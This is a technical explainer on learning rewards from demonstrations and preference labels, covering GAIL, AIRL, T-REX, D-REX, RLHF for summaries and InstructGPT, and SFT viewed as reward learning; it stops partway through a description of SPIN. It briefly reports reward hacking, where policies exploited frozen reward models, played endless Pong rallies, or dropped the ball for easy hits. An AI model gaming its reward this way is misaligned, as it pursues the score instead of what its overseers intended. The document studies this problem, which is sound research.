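GAIL compares policies by how often they take each action in each situation. Let $\rho_E(s,a)$ be the share of the demonstrator's time spent taking action $a$ in situation $s$, with later steps discounted, and let $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ be the same for the learner. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a learner whose shares are close to the demonstrator's will earn a similar long-term reward under any reward function that depends only on the situation and the action.

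Ho and Ermon proved that if the reward may be any function, with no penalty for complexity, then inferring a reward through IRL and training on it gives a policy whose shares equal the demonstrator's exactly. With a finite set of recordings, however, exact matching is a bad goal. The demonstrator's recorded share is zero for almost every possible situation, so the learner would have to avoid all of those situations. A discriminator gives a smoother comparison because it generalises from the recorded cases to similar ones.

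The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), a 2014 technique in which one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real photographs. GAIL repeats these steps:

1. The learner acts with its current policy, and the program records what it did in each situation.
2. The program adjusts the discriminator slightly, so that it gives higher outputs to the demonstrations and lower outputs to the learner's behaviour.
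3. The discriminator scores each of the learner's actions, and the program converts these scores into rewards.
4. Reinforcement learning moves the policy a small step towards higher total reward. A limit on the size of the step keeps noise in the estimates from ruining the policy.

The program never solves a complete planning problem for any one reward, and the discriminator, a neural network, finds its own features. If $D(s,a)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a recorded action came from the demonstrator, the objective is

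$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy and $\lambda$ says how much to encourage randomness. (Ho and Ermon used $D$ for the probability that the action came from the learner, which swaps the two terms.) The learner can affect only the second and third terms, so its reward for an action is $-\log(1-D(s,a))$.

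The best possible discriminator has a simple form. For each situation and action it has to maximise $\rho_E \log D + \rho_\pi \log(1-D)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\rho_E/D = \rho_\pi/(1-D)$, and therefore

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. The hardest was the humanoid, for which the smallest data set had 80 demonstrations of about 50 steps each. On that data set, behavioural cloning scored 1,397, a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching scored 5,093, and GAIL scored 10,201, about level with the demonstrator's average of 9,575. Tripling the demonstrations raised cloning's score only to 5,661. Cloning did better than GAIL on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11, while GAIL scored −67, worse than a random policy's −43.

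GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice. On the humanoid task, it learned from about 4,000 demonstrated steps and took 75 million steps of its own, which Ho and Ermon say is comparable to the practice needed to train the demonstrator from the true reward. The demonstrators were programs trained on a known reward, so the results don't show how well GAIL learns from human demonstrations, which include people's habits and mistakes.

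### Why the reward disappears

The discriminator's output depends on the learner as much as on the demonstrator. Suppose a driver spends 10% of the time behind slow lorries, braking for nine tenths of it and tailgating for the rest. The learner also spends 10% of its time behind lorries, but at first it mostly tailgates. With the best possible discriminator at each stage, the outputs and rewards are:

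| Share of time learner brakes | $D$, braking | $D$, tailgating | Reward, braking | Reward, tailgating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 6% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| 9% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the first row, the reward is much higher for braking than for not braking. In the last row, it is the same either way, because the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two drivers. If a developer trained a new car with this final discriminator, the reward would provide no incentive to brake.

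In practice, training often stops before the learner fully matches the demonstrator, so the discriminator still scores some actions higher than others. These scores reflect how that particular learner differs from the demonstrator. The discriminator might score braking highly only because the learner still brakes too seldom, and the same score would be wrong for a learner that brakes too much.

### A discriminator with a reward inside

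Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward would remain after training. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), starts from a discriminator of the form

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a\mid s)}$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the learner's probability of taking the action. The program knows this number and fills it in, so training the discriminator changes only $f$. The learner's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log\pi(a\mid s)$. Averaged over the learner's own actions, this is $f$ plus the entropy of the policy, so the learner is solving the maximum-entropy problem with $f$ as its reward.

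Behind a lorry, the demonstrator brakes with probability 0.9 and tailgates with probability 0.1. If $\exp f$ equals these probabilities, the classifier's output for braking is $D = 0.9/(0.9+0.1) = 0.9$ when the learner brakes with probability 0.1, and $D = 0.9/(0.9+0.9) = 0.5$ once the learner matches the demonstrator. The output is then 0.5 for both actions, as in GAIL, but $f$ is still $\log 0.9 = -0.11$ for braking and $\log 0.1 = -2.30$ for tailgating.

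This $f$ is the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy, which Cao and colleagues later showed to be a valid reward in the original environment. It is a poor one to take anywhere else, since it rewards doing what the demonstrator did even if that no longer works. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping. $h$ is meant to account for the value of the situation an action leads to, while $g$, which depends only on the situation, is meant to capture what the demonstrator wants. After training, the developer keeps $g$ and discards $h$.

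A reward that depends only on the state can survive a change of dynamics because it can't contain a hidden shaping bonus. In the commuter example, the reward for "turn left at home" mixed the length of a road with the value of where it leads. A reward that depends only on being in a place can't do this. Suppose $g$ differed from the true reward by shaping with some potential. The difference at home would then depend on the potential of the next place, and therefore on which way the commuter turned. But $g$ takes the same value at home for either turn, so the village and the bridge must have the same potential. If the same argument connects every place on the map, the potential is constant and shaping adds only a constant to the reward.

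Fu and colleagues' guarantee needs several conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state. A driver who cares about the fuel that each manoeuvre burns doesn't qualify unless the state records it.
- A chain of links joins all the states, where two states are linked if some third state, or one of the two, can lead to either of them in one step. A commuter who must alternate between home and the office breaks this condition, and letting the commuter sometimes stay at home for a day restores it.
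- The inferred reward makes exactly the demonstrator's policy optimal in the training environment, which assumes unlimited data and perfect training.

They proved that $g$ then equals the true reward up to a constant if each action also has only one possible outcome. Conversely, they proved that when the true reward depends only on the state, no reward that depends on anything else leads to the right behaviour under every possible dynamics.

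The theory also assumes that the demonstrator sometimes takes worse actions, because an action that never occurs has probability zero, and the logarithm of zero is not finite. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, a documentation page for the imitation software library, therefore says that the expert's policy must be stochastic.

### Moving the walls and disabling the legs

Fu and colleagues first tried AIRL on small random environments with 16 states, where acting in one state earned a reward of 1. When $g$ was restricted to depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was still optimal after the transition probabilities changed. Without the restriction, the policy in the changed environment did only slightly better than random actions.

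Two harder tests also changed the environment after the reward had been learned. In one, an agent learned to reach a goal by going round the left side of a wall, and then the wall moved so that only the right side was open. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and then lost the use of two legs. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives these average scores over five runs:

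| Method | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Whole-trajectory discriminator, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was nearly as good as the true one. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its two hind legs, earning about 41% of the score reached by training on the true reward. GAIL's policy was not trained in the changed environments, so its scores show the limits of reusing a policy. The unrestricted version of AIRL is a better comparison because its policy was trained there and still failed.

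In 2016, Finn and colleagues proposed a discriminator that judges whole trajectories instead of single steps, but they published no experiment with it. Fu and colleagues later found that it overfitted easily and gave the learner a poor signal even in the original environments.

When training and test conditions were the same, inferring a reward brought little advantage. With 50 demonstrations, GAIL scored 1,359 on the ordinary ant and unrestricted AIRL scored 1,239. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, GAIL scored 1,643 and unrestricted AIRL scored 1,840. Restricting AIRL's reward to depend only on the state lowered its half-cheetah score to 892.

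### What each method brings closer together

Cloning, GAIL and AIRL look like different procedures, but Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, showed that each one reduces a distance between the learner and the demonstrator:

| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_E \,\Vert\, \pi)$, averaged over the demonstrator's situations |
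| GAIL | Jensen-Shannon divergence between $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ |
| AIRL | $D_{\text{KL}}(\rho_\pi \,\Vert\, \rho_E)$ |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. With unlimited data, a learner flexible enough to copy the demonstrator exactly would bring all three distances to zero. The choice of distance matters when the learner is less flexible or the data is limited.

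Suppose a demonstrator approaching a fallen tree goes left 49.5% of the time, right 49.5%, and straight into the tree 1%. The learner can represent only two policies. One chooses each direction a third of the time, and the other goes left 98% of the time, right 1%, and straight 1%.

| Distance from the demonstrator | Equal thirds | Nearly always left |
|---|---|---|
| KL as in cloning | 0.36 | 1.59 |
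| Jensen-Shannon, as in GAIL | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| KL as in AIRL | 0.91 | 0.63 |

Cloning selects the policy that hits the tree a third of the time. Its distance weights each direction by how often the demonstrator takes it, so the heaviest penalty is for missing something the demonstrator does. AIRL's distance uses the learner's frequencies instead, which penalises doing what the demonstrator rarely does, so AIRL selects the policy that favours one safe side of the tree and nearly drops the other. GAIL's distance is less lopsided than cloning's, but in this example GAIL selects the same policy as cloning. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) likewise reports that cloning and GAIL often interpolate between different demonstrated behaviours, and that a method minimising the same KL divergence as AIRL more reliably imitates demonstrators with several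 behaviours.

Cloning also differs from the other two because it compares actions only in situations the demonstrator reached. To find out which difference explained cloning's poor results, Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL, a version of AIRL that still compares situations but uses the KL divergence in the same direction as cloning. With four demonstrations of the ant, cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607. The direction therefore made little difference, and nearly all of the gain came from making the learner visit the same situations as the demonstrator. This doesn't contradict Ke and colleagues, because Ghasemipour and colleagues did not test demonstrators who alternate between distinct behaviours and left that question open.

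FAIRL also shows that a training reward may have little to do with what the demonstrator wants. Its reward is $-h e^{h}$, where $h = \log D - \log(1-D)$. In the first row of the lorry table, this reward is −19.8 for braking and 0.24 for tailgating, the reverse of the driver's preference. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that the learner first spreads into behaviour that the demonstrator rarely shows, then gradually moves towards what the demonstrator usually does. The resulting policies were as good as AIRL's.

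### First attempts with text

A GAN for images trains its generator using how slight changes to each pixel would affect the discriminator's score for realism. This doesn't work for text, because a word can't be changed slightly. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the text generator as a policy and the discriminator's output as a reward for the finished text. To score an unfinished sentence, the program completes it several times at random and averages the discriminator's scores. Yu and colleagues hoped to avoid the compounding errors of ordinary next-token training, and for poems, speeches and music they reported better results than with that training.

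Later comparisons were less favourable to text GANs. In *TextGAIL*, Wu, Li and Yu (2020) recount a criticism by Caccia and colleagues that earlier papers had put the ordinary models at a disadvantage by sampling from them at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how far a model favours its most likely tokens. Lowering it gives better but less varied text, and doesn't require training a discriminator. Across a range of temperatures, the ordinary models offered a better trade-off between quality and variety than many of the text GANs.

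Wu and colleagues suspected that the discriminators were too weak to give useful rewards, so they started from pre-trained language models, with GPT-2 (117 million parameters) as the generator and RoBERTa (125 million) as the discriminator. Training diverged when they only added a pre-trained model to SeqGAN. Their method, TextGAIL, also needed smaller policy updates and human-written texts, which were mixed in with the generator's own and given a fixed reward. Its discriminator also compares a generated text with a human one for the same prompt instead of judging it alone.

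Human judges then compared TextGAIL's output with that of a GPT-2 model trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, making 500 judgements per task. They preferred TextGAIL's story endings by 60.5% to 23.4%, and its sentences built from three given words by 59.6% to 34.6%. They showed no significant preference for either model's image captions or news sentences written without a prompt. In one published example, the models had to finish a story in which Ben's father had just died in a car accident. The fine-tuned GPT-2 wrote that Ben was happy his dad was alive, while TextGAIL wrote that Ben mourned him.

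TextGAIL's discriminator remained useful as a reward. On a separate test, it picked the sensible ending of a story 79.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the fine-tuned GPT-2 and 92.8% for a classifier trained on labelled endings. Without pre-training it scored 51.2%, close to chance, so most of its ability to recognise a good ending came from RoBERTa and not from the demonstrations. Its scores had also not become uniform, probably because the generator's text never matched human writing. A newly trained classifier could still tell the two apart 77% of the time.

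These models were small and wrote one sentence at a time, and their gain over fine-tuning had already disappeared on the news data, where sentences averaged 27 words. Since 2025, researchers have revived the approach with much larger language models. Methods such as RARO, VARL and RAL train a discriminator alongside a model that reasons before it answers.

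## Why preference labels took over, 2017 to 2022

While some researchers were improving discriminators, others stopped inferring rewards from demonstrations and asked people to judge a system's behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) argued that demonstrations are of little use when people can't perform the task, as can happen when a robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's. Anyone can see whether a simulated one-legged robot has done a backflip, even though few people could steer it through one.

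The method trains the policy and the reward model at the same time. A person watches two video clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or says the two can't be compared. The reward model scores every moment of a clip, and training adjusts these scores so that the clips' totals predict the person's choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the current reward model, and new clips come from the policy's latest behaviour.

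On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 labels nearly matched training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels each, were more mixed. On Q*bert, the policy never got past the first level. On Enduro, a driving game, human labels worked better than the game's own score because annotators rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues ran each experiment with human labels only once.

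Preference labels also made it possible to train behaviours for which nobody had a reward function. With 900 labels, which took less than an hour to give, a one-legged robot learned to do one backflip after another and land upright.

The backflip supports the claim that people can judge what they can't perform, though none of these experiments compared labels with demonstrations. The argument still holds for tasks like this, but it is weaker for an email to a professor, which many people can write well.

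### Combining labels with demonstrations

A preference label also conveys little information. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimated that an annotator comparing clips provides only a few hundred bits per hour. In a difficult game, an untrained policy may also never do anything worth preferring. They therefore first trained the policy to imitate three to nine recorded games by an expert player, then improved it with a reward model trained on labels.

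The program also created labels without an annotator, by pairing clips of the early policy with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better. Ibarz and colleagues point out that this is close to GAIL, whose discriminator also learns to score the demonstrator above the learner.

In most experiments, a program simulated the annotator by preferring whichever clip had the higher game score. The next table shows average scores with 6,800 simulated labels. The last column includes the automatic labels.

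| Game | Expert | Labels only | Labels and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations helped most in games that require a lot of exploration. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, labels alone led to no progress, while labels and demonstrations together scored about 3,000 and 52,000. On Q*bert, a policy trained on demonstrations and 1,100 labels beat one trained on 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. On Enduro, where the expert was relatively weak, demonstrations lowered the score.

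About 1,000 labels were enough to beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. The clearest exception was Private Eye, where labels made performance much worse unless the program also used the automatic labels.

Ibarz and colleagues then tested whether a finished reward model could train a new policy from scratch. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policy exploited errors in the frozen model, and its predicted reward rose dramatically while its game score collapsed. This problem, called over-optimisation, still affects language models. The exploitation had not persisted during the original training because annotators saw clips of the bad behaviour and could mark them down. Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar problem on Pong when they collected labels only at the start. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless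 rallies.

Human annotators also taught policies behavior they didn't intend. On Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

Most methods that learn from demonstrations alone either look for a reward under which the demonstrator is close to optimal or match the demonstrator's behaviour directly. Either way, the demonstrator's performance is roughly the limit on how well the learner can do. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) instead proposed learning a reward that explains a ranking of the demonstrations.

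Suppose a learner driver records laps of 90, 80 and 70 seconds. A method that treats the best lap as optimal aims for 70 seconds. If someone ranks the laps, the simplest explanation is that shorter times are better, and a policy rewarded for shorter times will try for 60. The ranking doesn't prove that 60 would be better than 70, since the driver might consider anything under 70 seconds reckless. The policy can improve on the demonstrations only if the reward model extends the trend correctly.

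Their method, T-REX, fits a reward model to ranked demonstrations, using the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for comparisons between clips, and then trains a policy on the learned reward. A ranking of 12 demonstrations gives 66 comparisons, and cutting the recordings into short pieces yields thousands of training pairs. The demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning program at successive stages of its training, and their true game scores determined the ranking.

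T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. It scored 221 on Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but zero on Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. When crowdworkers ranked the demonstrations, they agreed with the true scores on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

Rankings are a form of preference label, although T-REX needs far fewer labels than Ibarz and colleagues used. Brown and colleagues also tried ordering the demonstrations by when the program had produced them, assuming that it improved with practice. This method requires a demonstrator that is still learning, but no judgements, and in most of the robotics tests it worked about as well as the true ranking.

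D-REX, from Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removes that requirement by making its own ranking:

1. Behavioural cloning trains a policy on the unranked demonstrations.
2. The program runs this policy many times, each time replacing a certain share of its actions with random ones.
3. It ranks runs with less noise above runs with more.
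4. T-REX learns a reward from this ranking, and reinforcement learning trains a new policy on it.

The method assumes that the cloned policy is better than random and gets steadily worse as noise increases. Suppose the clone chooses the best of many possible actions with probability $q$, and the program replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of its actions. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong actions is then about

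$$T\,\big(1 - q(1-\varepsilon)\big)$$

With $q = 0.6$ and 100 steps, this gives 40 wrong actions without noise, 70 when half the actions are random, and 100 when all are. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad and $q$ as the same everywhere. In tests on two robotics tasks and seven Atari games, the cloned policies' scores fell almost steadily as noise increased.

The paper gives these average scores:

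| Task | Best demonstration | Cloning | GAIL | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,700 | 2,072 |
| Half-cheetah | 188 | −116 | 85 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 0.3 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 62 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 738 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 554 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 365 | 1,123 |

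D-REX beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong, without any human judgements. On Pong, it did worse than a policy rewarded for every moment it stayed in play. Its Q*bert score comes from a known loophole in the game that allows almost unlimited points. The scores for every method are also somewhat inflated, because they come from the best of three training runs, and a developer who didn't know the true reward couldn't tell which run was best.

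The demonstrators made these tasks easier too, since they were programs that had stopped training early and had plenty of room for improvement. Brown and colleagues proved that a learned policy is certain to beat the demonstrator if

$$J^* - J_{\text{demo}} \;>\; \varepsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $J^*$ is the best achievable total reward, $J_{\text{demo}}$ is the demonstrator's, $\delta$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and $\varepsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the learned policy's features are from those of the best policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.01, the last term is 2. A demonstrator who falls short of the optimum by less than that may still be beatable, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The better the demonstrator, the more accurate the reward has to be.

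Systematic mistakes are a more serious problem for D-REX. If a driver always tailgates, the clone tailgates most when there is no noise, so the top-ranked runs contain the most tailgating and the learned reward is likely to favour it. Adding noise can reveal what the demonstrator does on purpose or out of habit, but it can't distinguish the two. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a method for demonstrators of varying skill, adds that in more complex domains performance may not fall steadily as noise increases. Adding random words to text would mostly teach a reward model to recognise gibberish, so a fluent email with an invented hospital stay would pass.

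### Summaries and instructions

When OpenAI applied reward learning to language models, it used preference labels. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) started with about 123,000 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the post's writer. These summaries were the demonstrations for SFT, and annotators made about 65,000 comparisons between summaries for the later phases of RLHF.

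Stiennon and colleagues gave several reasons not to stop at supervised fine-tuning. Its loss doesn't distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless choice between synonyms. It also trains the model to imitate bad demonstrations along with good ones.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) measured how often people preferred a model's summary of a Reddit post to the original poster's. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on preference labels won 61% of the time, while a model ten times larger trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) won 43%. For a label-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, summary length explained about a third of its advantage over SFT, but it still beat the posters' summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for length. When annotators rated summaries from 1 to 7, they gave the top mark to 45% of this model's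 summaries, 20% of those from the SFT model of the same size, and 23% of the posters' own.

This was strong evidence that labels and reinforcement learning together improve on SFT. But unlike the SFT models, the label-trained models had 65,000 additional human judgements, a reward that could score new summaries, and practice on their own outputs. Stiennon and colleagues didn't test a reward learned from the same 123,000 demonstrations, which would have allowed scoring and practice without the additional judgements. The demonstrators were also people finishing a Reddit post, so outperforming them doesn't show that labels are better than careful demonstrations. The win rate used to measure success also favours models trained on preference labels.

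*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the approach from summaries to written instructions of all kinds. OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 models on human data to produce InstructGPT. Earlier InstructGPT versions had learned only from demonstrations, but the reward for the new ones came from annotators' preferences between outputs. Annotators found InstructGPT's answers more appropriate than GPT-3's, and the models followed explicit constraints in the instructions more reliably. OpenAI again used the demonstrations for SFT and did not try to learn a reward from them.

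This division of labour became standard, and Zeng and colleagues still present it as the usual procedure in their 2026 tutorial. The experiments of these years justified adding preference labels to SFT, but they did not show how much of the improvement a reward learned from demonstrations could have achieved.

### What labels cost

Labels were cheap for Christiano and colleagues, who estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took five hours of work, worth about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with 25 dollars for computing. Text takes longer to judge than a two-second clip. At one minute each, the comparisons for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries would take more than 1,000 hours. The team also had to write detailed instructions, answer annotators' questions in a chat room and give them regular feedback, because annotators in an earlier project had approved of summaries the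 researchers considered poor.

A developer who keeps improving a model may have to keep buying labels. The loopholes in the Atari games appeared when a policy moved beyond the behaviour that annotators had seen, and the remedy was to label the new behaviour.

Even careful annotators disagree. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, annotators agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on only 73%. If everyone had the same taste and made independent random errors at the same rate, 73% agreement would mean that each person picked the better summary about 84% of the time. More labels would average out these errors but would not resolve differences in taste. If 60% of annotators always prefer the shorter summary and 40% always prefer the longer one, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the shorter one a reward 0.41 higher, and the policy learns to favour it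 for everybody. Demonstrators also differ in taste, but their demonstrations at least include both kinds of summary.

Labelling can also compromise privacy, because annotators usually have to read the prompt. InstructGPT's training used prompts that people had submitted to earlier versions of the model. A student who asks for help with an email about a late assignment may mention an illness, and an annotator who compares two drafts will see it. Someone writing a new demonstration for the same prompt would see it too. But a hospital could use its archive of doctors' letters as demonstrations and train a model on them without showing them to outside annotators, although the model might still repeat private details it had memorised.

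## Supervised fine-tuning as reward learning, from 2024

In 2024, several research groups began to learn rewards from the demonstrations that developers normally used only for SFT. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, describe this as a problem with two levels. At the lower level, reinforcement learning takes a reward $r$ and finds $\pi_r$, the best policy under RLHF's objective of reward minus a KL penalty. At the upper level, the developer looks for the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most likely:

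$$\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_r(y\mid x)\big]$$

Inserting the exact solution for $\pi_r$ gives

$$\log \pi_r(y\mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z_r(x)$$

A high reward for the demonstrated answer raises the likelihood, and high rewards for other answers lower it through $Z_r(x)$.

If the reward can be any function, every policy $\pi$ is optimal for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability. Searching over all rewards therefore covers the same policies as searching over policies directly, and the upper objective is the same as SFT's. In the earlier question about Australia's capital, training on the best rewards gives "Canberra" the demonstrator's own 60%, as SFT would. This makes it puzzling that learning a reward should help at all.

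Li and colleagues give an example in which the two methods differ. Three answers are equally likely under the reference model, and there is one demonstration, of the third answer. SFT pushes the probability of that answer to 100%, while their method leaves some for the other two. But the example assumes that rewards lie between 0 and some maximum $R$. The third answer then gets a probability of

$$\frac{e^{R/\beta}}{2+e^{R/\beta}}$$

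which is 58% if $R=\beta$ and 99% if $R=5\beta$. Without a maximum it would approach 100%, just as in SFT. The difference comes from restricting the reward, and ending SFT early would also leave the other answers some probability.

### Why the detour might still help

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar equivalence for preference labels. If the reward models and the policies can express the same scoring rules, then fitting a reward model and optimising a policy for it gives the same result as fitting the policy to the labels directly. The policy's own samples can't add information about what people prefer, because a reward model trained on the original labels scores them. Yet in practice the two-stage procedure usually gives better models.

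To find out why, Swamy and colleagues trained models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. In the offline version, they applied DPO to human preference labels. In the online version, they trained a reward model on the same labels, sampled 25 summaries for each post, and applied DPO to the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest. Both versions started from the same SFT model and took the same number of training steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used all the labels or only a small fraction. Online training also improved models already trained with offline DPO, without new labels.

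These experiments used preference labels, so they apply to learning from demonstrations only by analogy. Swamy and colleagues say the same arguments apply to SFT, but they did not test this.

One possible explanation is that a reward model lets developers train on extra prompts. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training by adding those from the SFT data, and the win rate hardly changed. The added prompts were also Reddit posts, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from other kinds of prompts.

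Training on the model's own outputs, another possible explanation, can't alone account for the usual gain from online training. When the labelled summaries already came from the SFT model, sampling more summaries from it and scoring them with a reward model did about as well as using the labels directly. In two further tests, the model still trained on its own outputs, but most of the gain disappeared. Online training added at most about one percentage point when the models wrote two-word summaries, and nothing when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written one.

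Swamy and colleagues favour a different explanation, that judging a summary is normally easier to learn than writing one, and they chose those two tests because of it. In a maze, a reward only has to identify the goal and the walls, while a policy has to give the right direction in every cell. If neural networks need less data to learn simpler rules, reward training will tend to find a simple reward, and reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Two-word summaries remove most of the difficulty of writing, while ROUGE-L makes judging as hard as writing because judging then requires the text of the human summary.

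A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the policy. Reward models that scored whole summaries also predicted held-out labels better than policies whose log-probabilities served as the reward, even though both started from the same model and used the same data. A policy has to score every token by how well the text could continue from there, which is harder to learn than a single score at the end.

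Nobody measured how complex the rewards and policies were, however, so this is only the explanation that survived the most tests. The result of the two-word test may also be due to such short summaries leaving little room for improvement. Learning from demonstrations adds another risk, because the simplest rule that separates demonstrations from a model's own answers may be a superficial one, such as length.

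### A learner that cannot copy the demonstrator

The equivalence with SFT also assumes that the learner can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study learners that can't. They use "misspecification" to mean this limit on the learner, not a wrong model of how the demonstrator chooses. For example, a humanoid robot might be able to complete the second half of a backflip but not the first. A robot arm may bring a peg to the edge of a hole but fail to insert it because it lacks a person's sense of touch.

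Such a learner has to make some mistakes, and more demonstrations won't change that. It can still choose among mistakes, but the demonstrations don't show which ones are costly, because the expert never made them. The learner has to try things out, with a reward to score the results. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues look for the policy that falls least short of the expert under whichever reward in a given class makes it look worst:

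$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r}\; J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi,r)$$

where $J(\pi,r)$ is the total reward of policy $\pi$. If the class contains the true reward, a small worst-case shortfall guarantees a small true one.

They prove that a learner with known environment dynamics and a finite list of policies can find a policy $\hat\pi$ for which

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{\pi}\|\rho_\pi-\rho_E\|_1 \;+\; \text{sampling error}$$

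Here $\rho$ measures how often a policy takes each action in each state, as it did for GAIL. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrated steps. The other term depends on the distance between the expert's policy and the policy closest to it. If $\gamma=0.99$ and this distance is 0.01, the term is 3, compared with a maximum possible total reward of 100.

The algorithm behind this theorem compares the policies in a tournament, which isn't practical for a neural network. A more efficient method starts the learner's practice in states the expert visited, so it doesn't have to find them by chance. This wastes effort if the learner could never reach those states by itself. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues got better results in simulated control and locomotion tasks by also using starting points from other recordings, such as imperfect runs, that covered states the learner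 could reach.

None of these tasks involved language, but small language models often learn from the answers of much larger ones. Suppose a large model names the capitals of 100 countries correctly and a small one can remember only 60. SFT trains the small model to name some city for the other 40, because "I don't know" never appears in the demonstrations. Practice helps a limited learner only if the reward ranks its mistakes correctly. A reward that penalised wrong answers more than "I don't know" would produce a more honest model, but a reward learned from these demonstrations may well give "I don't know" the lowest score, since it looks least like anything the demonstrator wrote.

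### Playing against an earlier version

Some methods avoid a separate reward model by keeping the reward inside the policy, as DPO does. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced one called SPIN. It starts from an SFT model and repeats two steps:

1. The current model, $\pi_t$, writes an answer $y'$ to each prompt in the demonstrations.
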